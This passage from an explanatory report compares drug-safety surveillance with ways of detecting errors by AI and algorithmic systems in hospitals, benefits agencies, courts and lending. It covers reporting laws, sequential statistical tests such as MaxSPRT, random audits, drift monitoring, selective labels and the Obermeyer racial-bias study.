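If *p* is 25%, the chance that someone notices at least one of ten wrong drafts is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. That would not help the patients who received the other drafts.

A person who notices an error also has to report it. If staff notice a quarter of errors and report one in 20 of those, the first report arrives after an average of 1 ÷ (0.25 × 0.05) = 80 wrong drafts. Doubling the share they notice would cut this to 40, while increasing the share they report tenfold would cut it to 8. The calculation assumes that reviewers notice errors independently, which is optimistic because a convincing error may fool nearly everyone. Where *p* is close to zero, as it was with OxRec, more reporting cannot help.

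### Getting people to report what they notice

In a trial in northern Portugal, published in 2006, Figueiras and colleagues randomly chose groups of doctors for a one-hour educational visit about reporting drug reactions. These doctors later filed about ten times as many reports as the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 28 times. Reports of unexpected reactions, which matter most for finding new harms, rose even more, though the numbers were small. The effect was strongest in the first four months and then weakened.

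Cheaper methods may not work as well. In a later Portuguese trial, published in 2012, Herdeiro and colleagues found that workshops increased doctors' reporting about fourfold over 16 months, while telephone calls made no clear difference. Both trials measured the number of reports, not how long regulators took to discover a new reaction. More reports should shorten that time if they concern the right drugs, but more reports about well-known side effects would help little.

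Britain has also accepted reports from patients nationwide since 2005, and in the first two years patients sent about a fifth of all Yellow Card reports. McLernon and colleagues found that the median patient report arrived 104 days after the reaction began, compared with 28 days for health professionals. However, some of what patients reported would not otherwise have reached the regulator. In the Dutch hospital study described earlier, reports from patients and relatives nearly doubled the number of injuries known from staff reports, though reviewers found far more injuries in the records.

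Patients and claimants may be even more important for catching AI errors, since they sometimes know facts about themselves that contradict the output. A claimant knows whether she worked in March, for example, but a patient whose scan was wrongly cleared has nothing to report until he falls ill.

Hospital staff are often unsure whether they have encountered an AI error. ECRI, an American patient-safety charity, surveyed 124 people, mostly hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Pennic (2026) reported the results in August.

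| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Had met an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year | 31% |
| Had not | 34% |
| Unsure | 35% |
| Reported that an AI error reached a patient or affected a decision about care | 9% |

The 9% is about 11 people, and the survey is too small to establish how common such errors are in hospitals. No one can tell how many correct outputs the respondents mistook for errors. The 35% who were unsure are more revealing, because a hospital would expect these people to know.

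ECRI announced the survey together with a new way to report AI errors through its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that has taken reports about medical devices since 1972. Health workers can report an error that reached a patient or one caught in time. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the sender what they find, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they confirm a hazard. The service could connect similar errors at different hospitals, but only if staff suspect the AI.

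Some hospitals are trying to fix this in their own reporting systems. MedStar lets staff flag a possible AI problem, but Ratwani called this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a similar flag and has reviewers with AI expertise examine some of the events. It also has a separate inbox for problems that aren't safety incidents. An automatic record of the software involved, like the one suggested earlier for benefit decisions, would be more dependable than these flags.

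### What the law requires

Companies may prefer not to report their errors voluntarily, so several laws require reports. However, these laws cover few of the institutional errors discussed so far.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
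| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and losses of control | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |
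| US medical device rules | Manufacturers, importers and health facilities | Deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers also report some malfunctions | Usually 30 days after awareness for manufacturers, 10 working days for facilities | In force |
| EU medical device rules | Manufacturers | Serious incidents | 15 days after awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat | In force |

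It is unclear when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. But the article applies to high-risk systems, and in July 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules for those. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider seems unlikely to have a practical duty to report on a high-risk system before the rules that classify it as one apply.

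Once the duty applies, it will still leave many errors unreported. A wrongly denied benefit would count only if it caused serious harm or breached a law that protects fundamental rights, and a provider may not recognise such a breach until a court has ruled. The definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. The Act also generally excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system would probably not have counted as AI.

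The duty also falls mainly on the provider, who may never hear how a decision turned out. The institution using the system has to inform the provider of a serious incident only if it identifies one.

Even good reports about the same AI model may go to different authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If another company builds benefits software on that model, reports will generally go to a national authority instead. Nobody has a mandate to combine the reports, so a fault in the shared model could look like several unrelated incidents.

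The American laws on frontier AI are even narrower. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended adverse-event reporting because even well-designed safety policies cannot prevent every harm, and suggested that existing regulators could often act on the reports. California's SB 53 then required only frontier developers to report, and only for extreme events. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would normally require a report if a hospital's chatbot misdiagnosed a hundred patients or an agency's language model wrongly denied a thousand claims.

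Device rules cover misdiagnosis only when the product involved legally counts as a medical device. Software that only drafts a doctor's notes usually does not count, although ECRI's respondents encountered it more often than any other AI tool. The device rules do not cover hiring, benefits, probation or court filings.

### A deadline that starts too late

The European Commission said in *AI Act* (2025), its announcement of draft guidance on Article 73, that the duty aims to detect risks early. The deadline can do little about that, because the total delay has two parts:

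time from first wrong decision to report = detection lag + time from awareness to report

A 15-day limit applies only to the second part. For OxRec, the 15 days would have started about seven years after the first wrong score, when the inspectors already knew of the fault. The drug companies' 15-day rule, described earlier, also applies only to the second part.

A deadline that starts when an organisation becomes aware of a fault could discourage testing. Careful checks give the organisation more to report, and it cannot miss the deadline if it never checks its decisions and so never learns of a fault. Regulators can reduce this problem by making reports less risky. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report under Article 55 as an admission of wrongdoing.

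Reporting duties can still help other institutions detect errors sooner. If one hospital reports a fault promptly and the regulator warns others that use the same software, they may find it years earlier. This depends on someone sharing the reports, and the AI Act does not require authorities to publish them.

A duty to look for errors is more likely to shorten the first delay. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that the Act prescribes no method. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the 2026 changes revised these monitoring requirements and postponed the high-risk obligations.

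Courts have gone further with false citations and can punish a lawyer for failing to check them. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), appellate courts have imposed fees and fines for unverified citations and referred lawyers to the bar. California requires its courts to adopt policies on false AI output, and its State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that every authority they cite exists and is accurate. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations. These rules apply before anyone discovers an error, but they do not require a lawyer who finds one to report it to a central body.

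So far, the threat of sanctions has not stopped fabricated citations from appearing in legal filings. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 filings with such citations, and the number was growing each year. Wider use of AI and closer scrutiny may explain part of the growth.

Software could reduce the work of checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether five AI models could find them. GPT-5 caught 84.4% when it could search for the sources, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of its alarms that were correct, was only 55%. If both figures cover the same excerpts, about 41% of its alarms were correct, so a lawyer would have to investigate roughly five alarms to find two real errors. GPT-5 needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and all the models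 performed poorly on subtle errors. People who cannot afford a commercial legal database may also be unable to open the cases they need to check, and their software may have the same problem.

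## Random audits, linked outcomes and repeated statistical tests

Active surveillance can find faults that nobody has noticed, which a reporting deadline cannot do, because investigators search records or samples on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. Health agencies have monitored vaccines this way for about twenty years and have learned a good deal about false alarms. An agency that uses AI could apply the same statistical methods to appeals or to a random audit of its files, provided someone can tell whether each decision was right.

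### How the Vaccine Safety Datalink finds harm

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 with four health maintenance organisations, which both insure and treat their members. By 2013 it covered more than nine million people at any one time. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) explains that a study number links each member's vaccinations to later diagnoses. Each organisation keeps the records behind its own firewall and sends a central team a few counts every week, such as how many children received a vaccine and how many of them then had a seizure.

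Unlike spontaneous reports, linked records show how many people received the vaccine and include illnesses that nobody blamed on it. Analysts choose in advance a handful of illnesses to watch, based on trials, early reports and published concerns.

The FDA's Sentinel System extends the approach to drugs. It grew out of the 2007 law that strengthened the agency's powers over drugs after approval. Insurers and health systems keep their records in a common format and run the FDA's queries on them. Sentinel mostly answers specific questions about a drug and does not test every drug every week. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, looked for recent studies that used rapid, repeated testing and found 18, all about vaccines. They suggest that vaccines suit the method because reactions usually appear within a known period and many people receive a new vaccine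 quickly. Other medicines may cause harm, such as cancer, that takes years to appear.

The Datalink's best-known discovery concerned MMRV, a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. In trials, it had caused more fever than separate injections, and fever can trigger seizures in young children. The dates below come from CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* and *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*.

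| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | The FDA licenses MMRV |
| February 2006 | First doses in the Datalink's analysis |
| 2007 | Weekly monitoring begins |
| August 2007 | Last of about 43,000 doses in the analysis |
| 27 February 2008 | CDC's advisory committee sees the results and drops its preference for MMRV |

Nine in 10,000 children had a febrile seizure 7 to 10 days after MMRV, compared with four in 10,000 after separate injections. A later analysis of twice as many doses also found about double the risk.

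The first alarm therefore came between one and two years after the first of these doses. Hashiguchi and colleagues found similar delays for some signals from spontaneous reports, so active surveillance was not obviously faster. But this harm would have been hard to find through reports, because about one in 25 young children has a febrile seizure at some point and a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the vaccine. Some of the delay also arose because the Datalink began its weekly tests about a year after children started receiving MMRV.

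The same system can give early reassurance. Soon after the meningitis vaccine Menactra went on sale in 2005, doctors reported several cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, in vaccinated people. According to Davis, the Datalink was already monitoring the vaccine and found no increase in the syndrome, then or over the next few weeks. Too few people had been vaccinated to rule out the risk, but the results helped officials decide to continue vaccination.

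### Why weekly tests need a higher threshold

When nothing has changed, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst runs it once, and repeating it every week raises that chance. If 52 weekly tests each used separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Analysts usually test a running total, so each week's data overlap heavily with the last and the risk grows more slowly. A standard two-sided 5% test of normally distributed data still has about a 32% chance of at least one false alarm if it is run 50 times as the data accumulate.

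The Datalink first used the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test allows repeated looks at the data, but the analyst has to choose in advance how large an increase to look for, and Davis recalls that a poor choice could reverse the conclusion. Suppose analysts expect 100 cases and see 120. If they test for a 20% increase, the data are about 6.5 times as likely under that increase as under no change. If they test for a doubling instead, the data are far more likely under no change, so the vaccine looks safe.

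The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which uses whichever increase fits the data best. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula for the log-likelihood ratio (LLR). With μ as the number of events expected so far and *c* as the larger number observed, it is

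LLR = (μ − *c*) + *c* × ln(*c*/μ)

Suppose a benefits agency has introduced new software. Judging from earlier years, appeals should have overturned 12 decisions by now, but they have overturned 24:

LLR = (12 − 24) + 24 × ln 2 ≈ 4.64

Since e^4.64 is about 103, these figures are roughly 100 times as likely with a doubled rate as with an unchanged one.

The agency compares this result with a critical value that it chose before surveillance began. The value depends on how many expected events the surveillance will cover. Kulldorff and Silva's tables give 3.51 for surveillance that ends at 12 expected events and 4.32 for surveillance that ends at 1,000. Each value keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole period, however often the agency checks the data. The result in the example exceeds both values, so it is a signal.

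Repeated testing requires stronger evidence. If the agency tested only once, when 12 reversals were expected, 19 actual reversals would be enough for a signal at the 5% level. With continuous testing it would need 23, but it could act before the period ended if the evidence was already strong.

The basic test can also signal after a single event if that event comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva suggest requiring at least three to six events before allowing a signal. Ruling out very early alarms allows a lower critical value later. When the true rate is double the expected rate and surveillance ends at 20 expected events, requiring six events raises the chance of a signal from 92% to 95% and shortens the average wait from 7.0 expected events to 6.6.

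### False alarms that the threshold cannot prevent

MaxSPRT controls false alarms due to chance, but it relies on an accurate expected number of cases. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports that the Datalink produced ten signals in three years, nine of them false. The Datalink monitored five vaccines for five to seven illnesses each, or 25 to 35 combinations. If each combination had a 5% chance of a false alarm, chance would explain only one or two of the nine. The paper also attributes the false signals to imprecise background rates, unsuitable comparison groups and changes in how doctors recorded illnesses.

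A more recent alarm shows how long such questions can take to settle. The FDA authorised an updated Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine on 31 August 2022, according to *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination*. On 13 January 2023 the FDA and CDC announced that Datalink data showed a possible increase in strokes among people aged 65 and over. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* reports that the signal weakened over eight weeks and had not appeared in any other monitoring system. Unusually few strokes in the later weeks that analysts used for comparison may explain part of the apparent increase.

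Late records also make the latest counts too low, as in the incident databases. Datalink studies have therefore waited 12 weeks for records to arrive, according to Gandhi and colleagues, so detection takes at least that long. During the pandemic, analysts avoided the wait by estimating how many records were still missing. Revisions cause trouble too, because most sequential tests assume that data already tested won't change, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*. Appeals raise both problems, since a tribunal may take months to rule and a higher court may then reverse the ruling.

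### Waiting for reports or auditing a random sample

An agency can avoid waiting for appeals by checking a random sample of decisions itself. Suppose it makes 500 decisions a day and 2% are wrong, which is ten errors a day. If the people affected recognise 5% of the errors and report 6% of those, the agency receives 0.03 reports a day and waits 100 days for three. If it instead audits 1% of decisions and the auditors catch 80% of the errors they see, it finds

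500 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.08 errors a day

and reaches three in about 38 days. It has to check only five files a day.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Days to three reports | Days to three audit findings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 8 |
| 2% | 100 | 38 |
| 0.5% | 400 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 750 |
| 0.01% | 20,000 | 7,500 |

The audit is always about 2.7 times as fast, because both waits lengthen by the same factor as errors become rarer. But at an error rate of 0.1% the audit takes two years, and at 0.01% it takes more than 20. A 1% random audit is therefore a poor way to find a fault that affects few people, such as Arkansas's mistake about cerebral palsy. The agency would do better to sample extra files from groups the software might handle badly.

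Reports can also be faster than audits. In this example the audit finds 0.8% of all errors, so reports are faster once people report a larger share than that. If claimants recognised half of all wrongful denials and still reported 6% of those, three reports would arrive in ten days. The audit helps most with errors that nobody has a reason to challenge, such as wrongful approvals.

The 80% catch rate also matters. To catch errors, auditors need evidence that the software did not use, or at least a correct rule to apply. In Michigan, staff who followed the software's logic trees had neither.

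Three findings do not prove that anything new has gone wrong. If 2% of decisions were already wrong when caseworkers made them by hand, the audit will keep finding about three errors every 38 days. The agency needs to know the usual rate of findings, preferably from an audit that used the same method before the software arrived. It can then use MaxSPRT to test for an increase. The next table converts Kulldorff and Silva's results into days, assuming a usual rate of 0.08 findings a day and surveillance that ends after 250 days, when 20 findings would be expected.

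| Error rate with the new software | Chance of a signal within 250 days | Average wait, if there is a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 45% | 109 days |
| 4% | 92% | 87 days |
| 6% | Almost 100% | 33 days |
| 8% | Almost 100% | 18 days |

Auditing five files a day would often miss a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, even though that rise means five more wrong decisions every day. A larger sample would help, but it would take proportionately more work.

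These figures also assume that the fault begins on the first day. Suppose instead that the error rate stays at 2% for 125 days and then doubles after an update. By day 250 the audit would have about 30 findings against an expected 20, and the LLR would be only 2.2, below the critical value of 3.63. If the agency had restarted the count at the update, it would have 20 findings against an expected 10 and an LLR of 3.9, which is a signal. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the agency should account for restarts when it sets the threshold.

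### Food-aid audits in the United States

American states already run random audits of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how each state draws a monthly random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information. In the 2024 fiscal year, they counted a payment as an error if it was more than $56 too high or too low.

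The auditors use information beyond what the original caseworker or software had, so they can find mistakes that a second reading of the file would miss. They also code each error by cause, separating computer programming errors from data-entry mistakes, misapplied policy and income that the household did not report. An agency could use those codes to look for a sudden rise in software faults.

But the audit's main purpose is to measure each state's annual error rate, not to give early warning of errors. In November 2026, the latest public records were still from the 2024 fiscal year. The sample also covers only households that receive benefits, so detecting wrongful denials requires a separate sample.

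From October 2027, states whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay at least 5% of their benefit costs. Many states are therefore considering a second check before payment. Chohlas-Wood simulated different ways to choose what staff check. One used a statistical model that ranks cases by their risk of error, another used an AI system that flags specific discrepancies, and a third combined the two.

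In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above 6%. Using risk scores alone brought 25 of them below 6%, using AI flags alone brought 19, and combining the two brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination could both reach the target, review based on risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

That saving depends on an AI system that Chohlas-Wood did not build or test. The simulation assumed that the system would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that staff would check each flag in five minutes and correct 80% of the real errors. At those rates, an hour spent on flags corrects nearly eight errors. An ordinary check of one part of a case took ten minutes in the simulation and had a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. The advantage held when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, but the comparison counts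 only review time and leaves out building the software.

Targeted checks of this kind cannot replace random audits. Staff would look where the model predicts errors, so they could miss a new kind of fault, and they could not estimate the overall error rate from the errors they found. Chohlas-Wood's risk model was itself trained on past random audits.

Thorough audits cost more than quick checks. If each audit took two hours, the five daily audits in the earlier example would cost $400 in staff time at the simulation's rate of $40 an hour. Tripling the sample would cut the wait for three findings from 38 days to about 13, but raise the daily cost to $1,200. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm another 25 days of wrong decisions would do.

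### Monitoring clinical AI for drift

Hospitals worry particularly about drift, a change in a model's performance as patients, equipment or medical practice change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes two ways to detect it. If a hospital knows the correct answers, it can compare the model's recent accuracy with its accuracy during validation and raise an alarm when the drop exceeds a set margin. Without those answers, it can check whether the model's inputs or outputs have changed.

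The first approach is more direct but may be slow. A hospital cannot fully judge predictions of death within 30 days until the 30 days have passed, and a probation service needs two years to judge predictions of reoffending within two years. Both must then collect enough cases to detect a change. Some outcomes never become known, and a model can alter others by prompting treatment.

Monitoring a model's inputs and outputs avoids the wait for outcomes. However, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* that it is hard to predict how changes in inputs and outputs relate to accuracy. A model may start to flag more patients because it has gone wrong or because more patients are ill.

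Both approaches can also miss a fault present since launch if the baseline comes from the same faulty system. OxRec's formulas were wrong from the start, so comparing its scores with those from its first year would not have revealed the error.

The choice of measure can also hide a fault. In a study described by Guan and colleagues, models that predicted kidney injury continued to rank patients about equally well over nine years, but their stated probabilities became less accurate. A hospital that tracked only the ranking would have missed this decline, even if its doctors were using the probabilities to choose treatment.

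There is little evidence on how long these methods take to detect a real fault in a hospital, or how often they raise false alarms. Andersen and colleagues found 39 relevant sources, of which a third were simulations and another third were opinion papers or narrative reviews. Only nine reported testing or using the monitoring method in clinical practice. A hospital can detect faults sooner by lowering a monitor's alarm threshold, but it then has to investigate more false alarms.

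### The radiologists' guidance

In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, the Royal College of Radiologists (2026) advises British hospital departments to list every AI product with its current version and installation dates, choose someone to monitor it, and regularly compare its results with pathology, patient outcomes or radiologists' reports. It also recommends particular care after changes to the software or scanners.

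Two of its cases show why. At one breast-screening site, an upgrade to the mammography system tripled the share of women whom the AI flagged for recall, to nearly half. Staff noticed because the share was so high. In the other, a hospital ran the old and new versions of a lung-nodule tool on the same scans. The two versions counted different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. A single report from the new version could have looked normal.

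In the guidance's example of a warning sign, disagreements between the AI and radiologists over collapsed lungs rise from 3% to 8%. The guidance suggests reviewing the affected cases and monitoring more closely. It lets each department choose the sample size, which largely determines how easily such a rise could occur by chance. If each audit covers 100 images, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one comparison in eight. With 400 images in each, it would occur in about one in 500.

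The guidance's simplest audit checks only images on which the AI reported a collapsed lung. This can reveal false alarms but not missed cases, which were the main fault in the Epic sepsis model. In a more thorough version, the AI's results are compared with radiologists' reports, and an expert settles disagreements. This still overlooks any case that both the AI and the radiologist missed, because their agreement is counted as correct. An independent reading of a random sample of images that both called normal would check for these shared misses.

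Disagreement may also fall because radiologists come to trust the AI and copy its mistakes, as some did in the trials described earlier. The audit will then show a false improvement. To avoid this, the guidance suggests starting in shadow mode, in which the AI analyses real images but clinicians do not see its results. The department can then compare two independent readings before the AI affects anyone's care.

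### Releasing a system in stages

In a staged rollout, some offices or hospitals start using the system while others continue as before. This lets the institution observe how staff behave once they see the output, which it cannot do in shadow mode. If the institution chooses the first group at random, it can compare the two groups' errors over the same months.

The Datalink's early history shows how comparisons with past years can mislead. In a trial run on old data, Davis and colleagues compared an older whooping cough vaccine with a newer one that they expected to cause fewer seizures. The newer vaccine looked worse, apparently because the health plans had become better at recording seizures over time. The expected benefit appeared only after the analysts adjusted for that trend. A benefits agency could similarly blame new software for a rise in appeals if it introduced the software just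 as a new legal-aid service helped more people appeal.

A comparison group solves much of this problem but requires more data. Suppose ten offices use the new software and ten similar offices do not, and appeals overturn 24 decisions in the first group and 12 in the second. The LLR was 4.64 when 12 was a reliable expected number, but it is only 2.04 here because the 12 is also subject to chance. The difference would still be fairly convincing in a single test, with a false-alarm probability of about 3%, but an agency that tested every week would need more cases.

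Unlike a drift monitor, a staged rollout can reveal a fault present from the first day. It can also reveal a fault shared by every supplier's product, provided the comparison offices use none of those products. Its main limit is that the comparison ends when the last office switches. The agency could keep a few randomly chosen offices on the old process for longer, though this becomes hard to justify if the new system is clearly better.

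## How AI errors surface differently from drug harms

Repeated testing of linked records comes from vaccine monitoring, and some medical researchers want to copy much more of the drug-safety system. But that system relies heavily on people noticing an injury, and many wrong decisions by software leave no noticeable sign. Software also has advantages over drugs, because an institution can record every use of it and rerun it on an old case.

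### The case for copying drug safety

In 2021, Embí wrote a commentary on a study in which IBM scientists compared ways to reduce bias in algorithms that predict postpartum depression. He argued that algorithms need the same scrutiny as new drugs, which nobody would give to patients without first making sure they were safe and effective, according to Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021). He also warned that algorithms are in some ways more complicated than drugs, because their effects depend on who uses them and how they fit into clinical work. In 2024, he told US government advisers that monitoring algorithms would need "new systems and approaches".

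Balendran and colleagues made a more detailed proposal, with an AI version of five drug-safety practices.

| Practice | For drugs | Proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Studies of larger and more varied groups, with periodic safety reports | Tests on data from other hospitals and later periods, and studies of how the system affects staff and patients |
| Case reports | Anyone can report a suspected reaction | Anyone can report a suspected error, with details of the software, the data processing and the events that led up to it |
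| Standard terms | A shared dictionary of medical terms | Shared terms for data, models and tests |
| Finding the cause | Stop the drug, or give it again | Reproduce the error, then test each part of the system separately |
| Publicising known harms | Labels that list side effects by seriousness and frequency | Similar documents for staff and patients, and a public database |

Balendran and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands how some widely prescribed drugs work, so drug regulators already have experience with opaque products. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which reports on a workshop, agrees that researchers can measure an AI system's effects without knowing its inner workings. But it warns against taking the comparison too far, because a drug has a stable chemical composition while an AI system changes over time and depends on its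 setting. Balendran and colleagues themselves doubt that MedWatch can cope with products that keep changing.

### Errors that leave no visible injury

A person harmed by a drug usually has symptoms that a doctor can examine, even if the doctor blames something else. If software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the refusal may look the same as a correct one. Spontaneous reports are therefore much less useful for detecting these errors, and there are no symptoms that might fade when the institution turns the software off.

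In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, Escher and Banovic (2020) studied an extreme case, the online tools that tell American households whether they are likely to qualify for benefits. To challenge an answer, people would need to know the rules they are using the tool to learn. The answer is not an official decision, so it leaves no paper trail, and some tools delete everything the user entered. Even if someone complains to a lawyer, the lawyer has evidence from only one household and can't tell how many others got a wrong answer.

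Escher and Banovic therefore designed an audit that does not depend on complaints. They generated realistic test households from census data and wrote a script that entered them into Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website. They also translated the state's eligibility rules into computer code, ran the same households through it, and compared the results. The website classified every test household as ineligible for subsidised child care, although at least 4.6% were potentially eligible. It also misapplied rules for the other benefits they tested.

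Drug regulators have no equally convenient test, because they cannot try a medicine on thousands of invented patients. However, the audit works only where the law allows a single interpretation, and a mismatch may come from an error in the auditors' own code. It also cannot measure how many real families gave up on applying.

### Decisions that hide their own outcomes

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which gave the problem its name, uses the example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person.

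The linked-record method of the Vaccine Safety Datalink works less well for loan decisions. Children who receive a different vaccine still have medical records, so analysts can compare seizures in both groups. But applicants whom a bank refuses have no repayment record at that bank. If the bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default, it knows about those 35 bad loans but not how many of the 300 people it refused would have repaid.

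*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes research which found that checking a credit algorithm only on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate and fair it is for applicants as a whole.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but weren't observed from outcomes that never happened. If a hospital's software advises against testing a patient for a disease, the patient still either has the disease or doesn't, and a prompt audit could find out. But when a bank denies a loan, nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

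Researchers have proposed ways to handle the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses a second model to predict them, but warns that these predictions can amplify existing biases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows when researchers can calculate only a range and what they must assume to get a single figure. The assumptions are roughly that accepted and refused people with the same recorded characteristics would have had similar outcomes, and that each kind of person had some chance of acceptance. The first assumption fails if a judge noticed something about the defendant that was not recorded.

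*The Selective Labels Problem* instead uses a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and each judge gets 100 defendants. The most lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return. A stricter judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. The analyst has the model pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If nine of those ten failed to return, releasing only the other 80 would have led to nine failures, compared with the stricter judge's 14. The analyst knows the outcomes for all 90 because the lenient judge released them, but can't tell whether the ten people that judge detained would have returned.

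The most direct solution is to accept a few people whom the model would refuse. If the bank lends to 30 of its 300 rejected applicants, chosen at random, and 24 repay, about 240 of the 300 would probably have repaid. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies a related idea, a résumé-screening algorithm that selects some candidates partly to learn more about people like them. A company can hold an extra interview at little cost, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random to test its software.

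Fixed eligibility rules largely avoid this problem. Whether a family qualified for child care last March does not depend on what happened to the family afterwards, so an auditor can check refusals as easily as approvals.

### Errors that appear only when cases are pooled

Some errors remain hidden even when every outcome is recorded, because no single case looks wrong. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found such an error in commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year.

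The researchers obtained risk scores and health records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for a programme that gave them more attention from nurses and doctors. It also asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

| At similar risk scores | Black patients | White patients |
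|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Average medical costs, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average medical costs, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, although their costs were about the same. The algorithm predicted costs, and the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs relative to White patients', even though it predicted costs accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cutoff. In the simulation, Black patients' share of the group above the threshold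 rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health. A doctor who considers one patient at a time cannot easily see that equally sick patients have different scores.

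Patients could not see the bias either, so there would have been no complaints for disproportionality analysis. The scores dated from 2013 to 2015, and the study appeared in October 2019, so the bias probably lasted at least four years before it became public.

The study used linked records, much like the Datalink, but detecting the bias depended on which outcome it measured. A drift monitor that compared predicted with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also check whether pairs of similar patients get similar results. That could have exposed the bias if the manufacturer had judged similarity by illness and not by past spending.

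### Changing versions and shared models

Drug regulators can add up reports over many years, but after each software update, older reports may no longer apply. Suppose a fault leads to one report every two months and the supplier releases a new version every month. After six months there are three reports, each about a different version. An analyst who counts reports for each version separately will see no signal, while one who combines the versions may include some that never had the fault.

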